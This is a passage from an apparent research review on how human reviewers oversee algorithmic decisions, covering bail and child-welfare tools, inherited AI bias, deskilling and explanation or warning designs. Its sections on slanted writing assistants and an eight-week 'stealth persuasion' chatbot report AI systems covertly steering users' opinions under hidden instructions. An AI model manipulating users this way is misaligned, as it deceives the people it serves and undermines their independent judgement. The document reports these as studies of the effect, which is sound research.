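The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had additional information, but they usually decided alone, from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. In Colorado, about five people heard the allegation before anyone looked up the score, and they checked the family's records together and talked until they all agreed. These habits may explain some of the difference in results, but the jobs differ in many other ways, and so do the comparisons behind those results. Most of the judges did worse than their algorithm would have done alone, but they might have done even worse without it.

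### Whom overrides help

Overrides can widen a gap between groups even when people with the same score get the same recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) examines about 142,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Before June 2011, judges could see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. A new law that month kept those categories and added a recommendation to set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

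Albright compared the change in these cases with the change among high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. The recommendation raised the share of defendants without money bail by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants and 9.4 points among Black defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, there would still have been a 3.3-point gap between the groups, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

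Most of this came from differences between judges. Those with more Black defendants followed the lenient recommendation less often. An invented example shows how this can happen even if no judge treats defendants differently by race. One judge hears 900 white and 100 Black defendants and follows the recommendation 60 percent of the time for each group. Another hears 500 of each and follows it 40 percent of the time for each group. Together, they release 53 percent of the white defendants and 43 percent of the Black defendants without money bail. Someone who reviewed only one judge's files would find no disparity.

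Individual judges may also have contributed. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, a 2019 version of Albright's study found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often when the defendant was Black.

In Allegheny County, human discretion worked in the other direction. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that workers narrowed the racial gaps in the algorithm's decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool had no significant effect on racial disparities in investigations. These findings are compatible because the first compares workers' decisions with those of the tool alone, while the second compares them with decisions made before the tool was introduced.

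The Colorado results on race are promising but tentative. When teams could not see the score, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. When they could see it, the rates were about the same. But only 170 of the children were Black, and some comparison groups had just over twenty children.

Grimon and Mills also tested whether the tool narrowed gaps in harm to children by race, ethnicity, sex and income. The estimated gaps narrowed, but the changes are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which the researchers later traced to an error in how their software ran the test. Their calculations do suggest that the teams protected some families from the algorithm, because following the scores alone would have led to more investigations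 of Hispanic and low-income families.

### Time, penalties and blame

Reviewers can use information the system lacks only if they have time to look at it. The number of minutes per case is only a rough guide to whether they can. A judge who asks no questions in a five-minute hearing learns little that was not in the report. The Colorado teams also had to decide within minutes, but one person looked up records while another took notes, and they could discuss what they found. A reviewer with only a few seconds per case could not even open the file, so her approval would add nothing to the system's output.

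Rules can make one kind of override harder than another. In Allegheny County, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating a high-scoring family, but not to investigate a low-scoring one. If the tool overestimated the risk for some group of families, that mistake was therefore harder to correct than an underestimate. Workers still sought approval quite often, though a more timid or busier workforce might have given up.

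Reviewers may also hold back from overriding a tool even without a formal rule against it. The EDPS notes that they may fear the consequences of rejecting a recommendation that later turns out to be correct. It also describes HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers had the final say over whether a suspect went to court or into a rehabilitation programme, but they often followed the tool.

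People in such jobs risk more blame for being lenient than for being harsh. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake is visible only when she is lenient and something goes wrong, which gives her a reason to be harsh whatever the evidence. Albright argues that Kentucky's recommendation weakened this reason. If a defendant released without money bail committed a crime, some of the blame would fall on the legislature that had recommended release.

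The evidence for this explanation is fairly good, though indirect because nobody measured how much blame the judges expected. Judges already had the risk categories, so the recommendation added little information about the defendant. It still increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by about 50 percent according to the 2024 draft, or by 30 to 40 percent according to another version of the paper. Some judges may have ignored the categories until the law made them mandatory, which would exaggerate the effect. Albright therefore looked separately at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, yet the share without money bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points.

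Judges in Kentucky became more lenient when following a recommendation protected them from blame, but following a biased recommendation would protect a reviewer just as well. If she overrode it, she alone would answer for the result, so a reviewer who suspects bias but cannot prove it has an obvious reason to let the output pass.

Greater public scrutiny does not necessarily improve decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to account for their decisions. But *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct barely changed, which suggests that following the algorithm more often did not make the judges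 more accurate.

At worst, an organisation may want a reviewer mainly to take the blame. Elish, who co-coined the term "liability sponge", also calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The person nearest an automated decision absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company that runs it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending, warn that rubber-stamping is especially harmful when a company has put a person in the loop so that it can attribute liability to that person. If a loan officer takes the blame for a discriminatory refusal that she could not have prevented, her employer has less reason to repair the model.

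## How reviewers change with continued AI use

The child-welfare workers who corrected faulty scores in Allegheny County had learned their job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues followed them for only about seventeen months afterwards. A reviewer who has used the same system for ten years might catch fewer of its mistakes. She may have absorbed its biases or opinions, or lost the skill needed to do the work without it. Researchers have looked for all of these changes, but usually within a single session.

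### Bias that stays when the system goes

Inherited bias is an AI system's bias that persists in a person's decisions after the person stops using the system. Vicente and Matute (2023) looked for it in three experiments about an invented disease, reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants saw images of tissue with dark and light cells and decided whether each patient was ill. Half learned that more dark cells than light meant illness, and the other half learned the opposite. Everyone had to pass a practice round before starting.

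Some participants then saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each image, which they believed came from an AI system. The labels were right for five of the six mixtures of cells and always wrong for the sixth, in which 40 percent of the cells were dark and 60 percent light. This mixture was harder than most, but people working without the labels rarely got it wrong.

The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, tested only whether people followed incorrect labels. Students who saw the labels misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten mislabelled samples, compared with 0.7 among those who worked without labels. In the other two experiments, Vicente and Matute removed the labels partway through or introduced them late. The table shows how often people misjudged the mixture that the AI got wrong.

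| Experiment | Group | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (199 people) | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third (197 people) | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, the AI raised people's error rate by 29 percentage points while they could see its labels. After the labels were removed, the increase was 13 points, a little under half as large. In the third, most of the increase remained after the labels were removed, and the drop was not statistically significant.

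People also extended the bias to images the AI had never labelled. Both experiments included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had started with the AI classified an average of 3.7 of these five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for those who had started without it. A recruiter who had learned from a system to mark down two-year career breaks might likewise start marking down six-month breaks.

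Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People who have been reading labels may need time to start looking carefully at the images again, in which case their errors should fall with a little practice. Or they may have learned a wrong rule from the AI. The third experiment favours the second explanation. People's errors did not fall significantly over the 40 images they classified alone, and slow readjustment would not easily explain why they applied the bias to new samples.

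The paper calls this a long-term influence, but participants took the test without the AI in the same session in which they had used it. Nobody checked whether they would have made the same errors the next day. In both experiments, the standard deviations were about as large as the average error rates or larger, which suggests that some people copied the AI a great deal and many hardly at all.

The last row of the table matters most for choosing reviewers. Doing the task alone first did not protect people from the AI's bias, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. People who had just classified 93 percent of these samples correctly misjudged 37 percent of them once the wrong labels appeared. This is a reason not to rely on prior experience alone, though classifying 40 images is not the same as the Allegheny County workers' years of working with families.

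Most participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment 81 percent said they had noticed some, and many followed it anyway.

The same researchers found this pattern again in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. In the first experiment, 59 students who had been told nothing about the AI's accuracy misjudged the mixture it mislabelled 29 percent of the time while using the AI and 19 percent of the time after it was removed. That experiment had no group that worked without the AI throughout, but the third did, and people who had used the AI again made more errors than those who had not. The paper also cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians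 had intuitively worked out which criteria the model used. The case study is closer to real work than the experiments, which used an invented disease, but one case is not enough to tell how common such changes are.

### Drift in people's own answers

Vicente and Matute's participants saw the AI's label while deciding. In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), people answered before seeing the AI's response. The experiments involved 1,401 participants in all.

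In one experiment, people saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad. An initial group of 50 people called 53 percent of them sad, a slight bias. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on those answers, and it called 65 percent of new sets sad. The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent, and leaning towards the more common answer helped it predict them.

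Another 50 people then worked with this network. On each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had called 49.9 percent of the sets sad. In the last block of trials, 61.4 percent of their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, were "sad". This closed about three-quarters of the gap between their judgements and the network's.

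*Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. This stops the recommendation from influencing their judgement on that case, but Glickman and Sharot's participants did this and their judgements still moved towards the system's over a few hundred cases. A recruiter who scores each applicant first could come to agree with a biased system in the same way, and her records would make the agreement look independent.

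Participants' own bias did not increase when they saw another person's answers instead of the network's. This was partly because the other people's answers were less biased, and partly because participants gave more weight to answers they believed came from an AI. They changed their answer 11 percent of the time when another person disagreed with them, and 32 percent of the time when Glickman and Sharot presented the same kind of answers as coming from an AI.

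Whether people's judgments get better or worse depends on the system. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of a field of moving dots was drifting to the right, working with three algorithms in turn. One always gave the correct answer, another overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and the third was unbiased but erratic. With the biased algorithm, people's overestimates rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. With the accurate one, the average size of their errors fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Practice alone does not explain the improvement, because the order of the algorithms varied and people did better with the accurate one than with either of the others.

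So AI use can also improve a reviewer's judgement. This is only limited reassurance, because an algorithm that is always right gives reviewers correct answers to learn from but doesn't need them to check it. A real system might improve a recruiter's judgement on the cases it handles well and distort it on the others, and she would have trouble telling which was happening. Participants in the dots experiment thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them much more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

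Glickman and Sharot also tested whether AI-generated images change people's judgements of others. They asked Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, for pictures of a financial manager, and 85 percent of the results showed white men. Participants looked at six faces at a time and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32 percent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 percent afterwards. The figure did not rise in a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead. The participants received no recommendations, so a recruiter might pick up a similar bias from the illustrations in a training course.

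Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to find out whether the changes last. In the tasks with faces and dots, people saw the AI's answers throughout, as most reviewers do. For these reviewers, how far their judgement moves while they use the system matters more than what happens after they stop using it.

### Slanted writing assistants

A reviewer's standards also include views about what is fair or important, which labelling tissue or estimating dots doesn't require. Research on writing assistants comes closer to testing whether AI changes those views.

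In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that used the language model GPT-3 to suggest ways to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

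People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue its side in their posts. Haste explains part of this, since those who finished quickly shifted the most, but people who spent four to six minutes also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction.

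Most participants did not object to the assistant's slant. Only 10 percent of those who shared its opinion disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30 percent of those whose opinion it contradicted. These figures may understate how many noticed the slant, because someone could see that a suggestion was one-sided and still find it reasonable. The grouping by opinion is also approximate, because Jakesch and colleagues asked about participants' earlier opinions only after the task, when the assistant had already slightly influenced their answers.

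Still, the difference between 10 and 30 percent matters for oversight because it suggests that people who share a system's slant are the least likely to see it. A reviewer who gradually adopted that slant would become less likely to notice biased comments.

Members of the same team later tested more serious subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues) reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose opinions again moved towards the assistant's. The effect was weaker when people read the same suggestions in ordinary text, so writing with the assistant had an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves.

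In a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, the views of people using AI auto-complete shifted by almost half a point on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The shift also appeared among people who had accepted none of the suggestions. This matters for reviewers because a recruiter who rejects a system's comment has still read it. About three-quarters of participants with an AI assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

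These experiments measured opinions in the same session as the writing. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their study was probably temporary, and they debriefed participants afterwards. They deliberately used a strongly opinionated assistant. Most commercial products would be less consistent in the opinions they express, but people use them for months.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

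*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether small shifts in people's views add up to a large one over eight weeks of exposure. The study had 3,160 participants. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

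Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes/no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that short survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an argument.

A large field experiment lasting eight weeks is the best evidence against the idea that exposure to a slanted system steadily reshapes people's views. The exposure had so little effect that the result weakens the suggestion by Buijsman and colleagues that shifts accumulate with repeated use. It also makes it harder to extrapolate from one session with a writing assistant to years of use.

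Reviewers are likely to meet the same slant more often than chatbot users do. People rarely have reason to discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and they can change the subject, but a recruiter has to read the system's comment on every applicant. If she reviews 50 applicants a day and the comments mention career breaks for a tenth of them, she will meet the slant 25 times in a five-day week. The chatbot also argued against its users' existing beliefs. People in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues were more likely to notice a slant that opposed their views, but a biased recommendation will often agree with the reviewer.

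Political views may also be more settled than working standards. Most people have heard arguments about economic policy before, and friends and news reports keep reminding them of their position. A new recruiter may have no settled opinion about how much an unbroken career should count. Nobody seems to have run the eight-week experiment with a work tool that comments on every case, so we don't know whether its result holds for reviewers. It is still a good reason to expect less change than the short experiments imply.

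The effects of open persuasion can last for weeks. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on studies in which people talked to chatbots that argued for a candidate or a political position. A month later, about half of the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States. A score of 40 or a short comment gives people much less to remember than the evidence and arguments those chatbots presented.

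### Lost ability and lost confidence

A reviewer could become less skilled even if her values and standards stay the same. "Deskilling" covers several changes that affect oversight differently. She may lose the ability to judge a case, or keep it but lose confidence in it. She may also do badly for a short time after the system goes down, only because she is used to having help.

Ability and confidence affect a reviewer's errors differently. The recruiter in the earlier example flags and reverses 60 percent of wrong outputs and 10 percent of correct ones. In signal detection theory, her sensitivity (d′) falls if she becomes less able, and her threshold for objecting (c) rises if she becomes less confident in her objections. The table shows the effect of a 0.5 fall in d′ and of a 0.5 rise in c when a system makes 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000.

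| Recruiter | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 60% | 10% | 115 |
| Less able | 50% | 15.1% | about 170 |
| Less confident | 40% | 3.7% | about 65 |

The less able recruiter misses more wrong outputs and overrides more correct ones. The less confident recruiter makes fewer errors overall because she objects less often, and most of her objections were mistaken. But she lets through 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations instead of 20, and if the ones she lets through mostly concern non-native speakers, the applicants she was supposed to protect are worse off.

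Much of the research that Buijsman and colleagues cite does not separate these changes. In a 2023 study by Wessel, financial professionals said that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do their tasks without it. They were describing a loss of ability, but the evidence is self-reported. In several experiments described earlier, participants misjudged how far AI had influenced them, so the professionals may also misjudge what they have forgotten.

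Buijsman and colleagues cite work by Goddard and others as evidence that relying on AI made doctors less confident in their own diagnoses. Their lower confidence may be a mistake, or it may be realistic if the system is better than they are. It does not show that their diagnoses got worse.

Dowling and Leech (2014) found that auditors who had mainly worked with audit support systems were less able to perform audit tasks than others with similar experience. The systems were ordinary software by current standards. The study also compared different auditors rather than following the same ones over time, so the difference may reflect how the firms that relied most on such systems hired or trained their auditors.

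Buijsman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Darvishi and others (2024), in which students reviewed one another's work with an AI tool that prompted them to improve their comments. After the researchers removed the tool, the students wrote shorter and more generic feedback, and more of it needed revision. Buijsman and colleagues accept that this may not be deskilling. The students did worse without the tool than with it, but they may not have become worse than they were before they used it.

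In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, people discussed issues such as housing and immigration with an AI that tried either to strengthen or to weaken their views. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days and showed no sign of increasing it. A tool that only scores applicants does not argue with the recruiter, but one that also defends its scores in conversation might have a similar effect.

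People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. In a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50 percent and the group without it 67 percent. The AI group did not finish the task significantly faster.

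The largest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program fails, a skill programmers need when they review AI-written code. But the trial was short and measured what people had learned from one task. The developers with AI were no worse at programming than when they started, and they might have caught up with more practice.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) is the best-known study of skill loss at work. It covers doctors who look for growths in the bowel at four Polish centres, which introduced AI at the end of 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

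The centres used AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

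This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance when AI help is removed, because it compares doctors' unaided work before and after they began using AI. If AI caused the whole change, using it led doctors to find adenomas in 6 fewer patients per 100 when they worked without it.

But the study was observational, and every centre introduced AI at about the same time, so it had no similar group of doctors working without AI for comparison. The patients examined before and after may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The doctors may also have been busier, since the centres contributed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one.

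Another result points towards such explanations. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations in the later period, which was below their earlier rate without it. Trials have generally found that these systems help doctors find more adenomas, so unless this system was unusually poor, something else probably made adenomas rarer or harder to find that winter. That would explain part of the fall, but not necessarily the gap between examinations with and without AI.

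Even if AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. A doctor who has done thousands of colonoscopies is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. She could more easily get into the habit of waiting for the system to mark something, and search less carefully when it is off. That habit might disappear within days of working without AI, whereas lost knowledge would take longer to rebuild. Budzyń and colleagues did not follow the doctors long enough to tell which had happened.

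The cause makes no immediate difference to the patient. A doctor who searches less carefully will miss adenomas that the AI also misses, and finding those is her main contribution as a reviewer. The study did not measure how often this happened.

### How long researchers followed people

Most of this research covers far less time than a reviewer spends in the job.

| Study | Time with the AI | When researchers measured the effect |
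|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute (2023) | 40 or 60 images | Same session |
| Glickman and Sharot, faces | 300 trials | During use |
| Jakesch and colleagues | One short post | Same session |
| Shen and Tamkin | One programming task | Quiz afterwards |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks | After eight weeks |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Up to three months | During those three months |

The auditors had used their systems for longer, but Dowling and Leech did not observe them changing. None of these studies tested whether months of use made people worse at catching the system's errors, the effect that matters most for oversight.

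Vicente and Matute came closest to measuring how reviewers change with continued AI use, though only over minutes. In their second and third experiments, people misjudged more of the last five samples the AI mislabelled than of the first five. Each of these mistakes was also a failure of oversight, because the person had not corrected a wrong label. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have grown tired, become used to the labels, or come to trust them more. Tiredness alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because people who judged the same samples without AI made few errors throughout.

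A direct test would give the same mix of correct and wrong outputs to new reviewers and to people who had used the system for a year, then compare how often each group caught the wrong outputs and how often it flagged correct ones. Ideally, it would follow the same people over time, so that differences in who stays in the job did not distort the result. If the share of wrong outputs caught fell from 60 to 50 percent, researchers would need about 390 wrong outputs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. A system that is wrong 5 percent of the time would produce that many in about 7,800 ordinary cases per group, so few employers could run the test without planting wrong outputs among the real ones.

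## Warnings, explanations and the division of work

Finding out whether reviewers are getting worse can take years. In the meantime, employers can change what a reviewer sees, when she sees it and how much of the work she does herself. Researchers have tried several such changes, mostly in medicine, where later tests can show whose diagnosis was right. Few of these trials used a biased system.

### Explanations

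An explanation shows the reviewer some of the basis for an output, so that she can reject the output if that basis is poor. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They asked 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

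According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, participants first assessed two patients without AI and were right 73 percent of the time. They then assessed six patients with predictions from an AI model. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the participants also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model relied on. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

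| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and the difference was not statistically significant. This surprised the researchers, who had tried to make the flaw obvious.

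In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A bright patch over a bone shows the part of the image the model used, but the clinician still has to work out that bone density indicates age and that the model is treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. Participants in the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues similarly had to infer an applicant's gender from the name of a college, and few did so unaided.

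People may also not study explanations closely. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) attributes much over-reliance to people using quick rules of thumb instead of analysing what they see. An explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made doctors agree more often with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained significant errors.

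The *JAMA* experiment is one of the few tests with a system that was wrong about a particular group. But it measured accuracy across all patients, so it does not show how much lower accuracy was for the oldest ones. The participants were also answering an online survey, and might have examined the heatmaps more closely if their answers had affected a real patient's treatment.

Newer research has not shown heatmaps to be much more useful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with AI predictions and 88.5 percent when they also saw a map of what had influenced the predictions. The gain from adding the map was not significant. Another study in the review found that people understood and trusted a system more when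 its explanations showed what would have changed the output. This does not show that they caught more errors, and more trust could lead them to catch fewer.

Source citations are a different kind of explanation, because the reviewer can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. For each one, the physicians gave their own answer, saw the system's answer with excerpts from medical literature, judged whether the excerpts supported it and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

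When physicians were right and the system was wrong, they kept their answers in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. There were few cases, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so some physicians may have found a citation convincing because they already doubted their own answer. Citations were still a useful guide overall, since the system was right on 93 percent of the questions where most physicians saw support and 66 percent of the others. Reviewers who trust a well-supported answer will usually be right, which makes it hard for them to notice when such an answer is wrong.

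Buijsman and colleagues also conclude that current explanation techniques are not enough. In the experiments they cite, explanations did not help users reject more wrong outputs or predict what a system would do with a new input. They do not rule out that better techniques could help.

### Uncertainty scores and outlier warnings

A warning might work better than an explanation, since the reviewer only needs to know which outputs to examine. An uncertainty score estimates how likely an output is to be wrong. An outlier check tests whether the input resembles the system's training data. In its simplest form, it measures how far the input lies from the average:

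distance = |input − average| / standard deviation

Suppose the recordings in a hiring system's training data had an average background noise of 40 decibels, with a standard deviation of 5. A recording with 60 decibels of noise is 4 standard deviations above the average, so a check with a cut-off of 3 would warn the recruiter. Practical checks combine many features, because values that are ordinary on their own may rarely occur together.

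People seem to need warnings when an algorithm's inputs are unusual. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) cites research by Chiang and Yin in which lay users without instructions relied on an algorithm even more when its inputs differed from the training data. It also cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which outlier warnings helped users make better decisions.

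Neither kind of warning is likely to expose a confidently biased model. Suppose past recruiters rejected 90 percent of applicants with career breaks, many of them unfairly. A system trained on those decisions will predict rejection with 90 percent confidence, which is perfectly calibrated to what the recruiters did. An uncertainty score of this kind measures how well the system can predict the old decisions, whether or not they were fair. An outlier check won't help either, because the training data contain plenty of career breaks.

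Outlier checks are more promising for groups that rarely appear in the training data. If few of the recordings came from non-native speakers, a check might send their applications to the recruiter more often. But the warning creates a new disparity if those applications then wait a week longer than the rest.

Some designs hide doubtful outputs. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians treating patients with respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. In one group, the system hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers the diagnoses where the system's predictions were nearly all wrong.

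| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment but went without |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message in their place | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions eliminated most of the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still left too many patients untreated. They may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although each had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before did almost as well as without AI. They were also older and more often physicians, so experience with the tools may not be the reason.

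A recruiter could make the same mistake and count the system's failure to score an applicant against her. Jabbour and colleagues also had an advantage that an employer would lack, because they knew the right diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction. An employer could use only the system's own uncertainty to decide which outputs to hide, so it would still show the biased outputs that the system was confident about.

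In their reply to Sass, Buijsman and colleagues add that uncertainty scores are still difficult to calibrate, and that frequent warnings cause alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to them. They support training in digital literacy but doubt that it is enough. A 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues, cited in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, provides some evidence for this doubt. In that study, training in AI literacy did not eliminate automation bias among people making diagnoses with a language model.

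Buijsman and colleagues also suggest using several models to explore possible decisions and their consequences, so that people don't start from a single recommendation. This would give a recruiter more to consider, but models trained on the same unfair decisions would probably produce similar outputs.

### Defeaters

A reviewer can also get reasons to doubt an output from outside the system. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend giving her defeaters, which are pieces of information that give a reason to doubt an output or favour a different conclusion. They distinguish undercutting defeaters, which weaken the link between the evidence and the conclusion, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence against the conclusion itself. These are the usual terms in epistemology, but *Autonomy by Design* calls the first kind "undermining" and, confusingly, the second "undercutting".

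The NarxCare system predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted to them, based on the medicines the patient has bought. These may include painkillers for a sick pet, which have nothing to do with addiction. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a supporting system could highlight prescriptions from vets, or that doctors could take patients' explanations into account.

They classify the pet's prescription as evidence for a different conclusion. By the standard definitions, it looks more like an undercutting defeater, because it explains the purchases without showing that the owner is not addicted. A medical examination that found no signs of addiction would be a rebutting defeater.

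The difference can be put in numbers. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use a measure from the philosopher Kotzen for how strongly evidence E supports a hypothesis H:

support = log [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

Suppose that 5 percent of patients who ask for opioids are addicted, and that the system flags 80 percent of them and 10 percent of the others. Addicted patients are then 8 times as likely to be flagged, and a flagged patient has about a 30 percent chance of being addicted. If the doctor learns that all the suspicious purchases were for a dog, the patient would have been flagged whether addicted or not. The ratio drops to 1, so the flag no longer supports addiction, and the chance returns to 5 percent. If instead the purchases were for the patient, but an examination finds no signs of addiction, as it would for 20 percent of addicted patients and 90 percent of the others, the flag is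 still evidence of addiction, but the examination lowers the chance to about 9 percent.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp decide which defeaters a reviewer needs by borrowing an engineering method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, in which designers list the ways a system can fail and prepare for each. They list five causes of wrong outputs: general inaccuracy, inputs that differ from the training data, missing information, bias, and correlations that reflect no real cause. If the system lacks information, the people it assesses could supply it. To expose bias, the screen could show that the output would change if the applicant's gender were different. They cite a 2019 study by Dodge and colleagues in which such comparisons helped people notice bias. Changing the gender won't reveal bias if the system never receives it and uses the applicant's college as a proxy, so designers have to know which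 features to vary.

Evidence against an output also has to reach the reviewer in time. In 1988, the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, after the crew mistook it for a military aircraft. The crew had a list of commercial flights but missed this one because the room was dark, the ship was turning sharply and the area had four time zones. A screen on the other side of the room showed that the plane was climbing, which an attacking aircraft would not have done.

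Even a doctor who knows about the sick dog may not feel free to act on that knowledge, because NarxCare labels doctors who prescribe more than it advises as overprescribers, and they risk losing their licence. Buijsman and colleagues admit there is little evidence yet on how well defeaters work in practice.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

If a recruiter sees a score of 40 before judging an applicant, she may look for reasons the applicant deserves it. Recording her own judgement first is meant to prevent this anchoring. It is one of the "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick, intuitive decisions and make people think a case through. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such measures reduced over-reliance on AI significantly more than explanations did.

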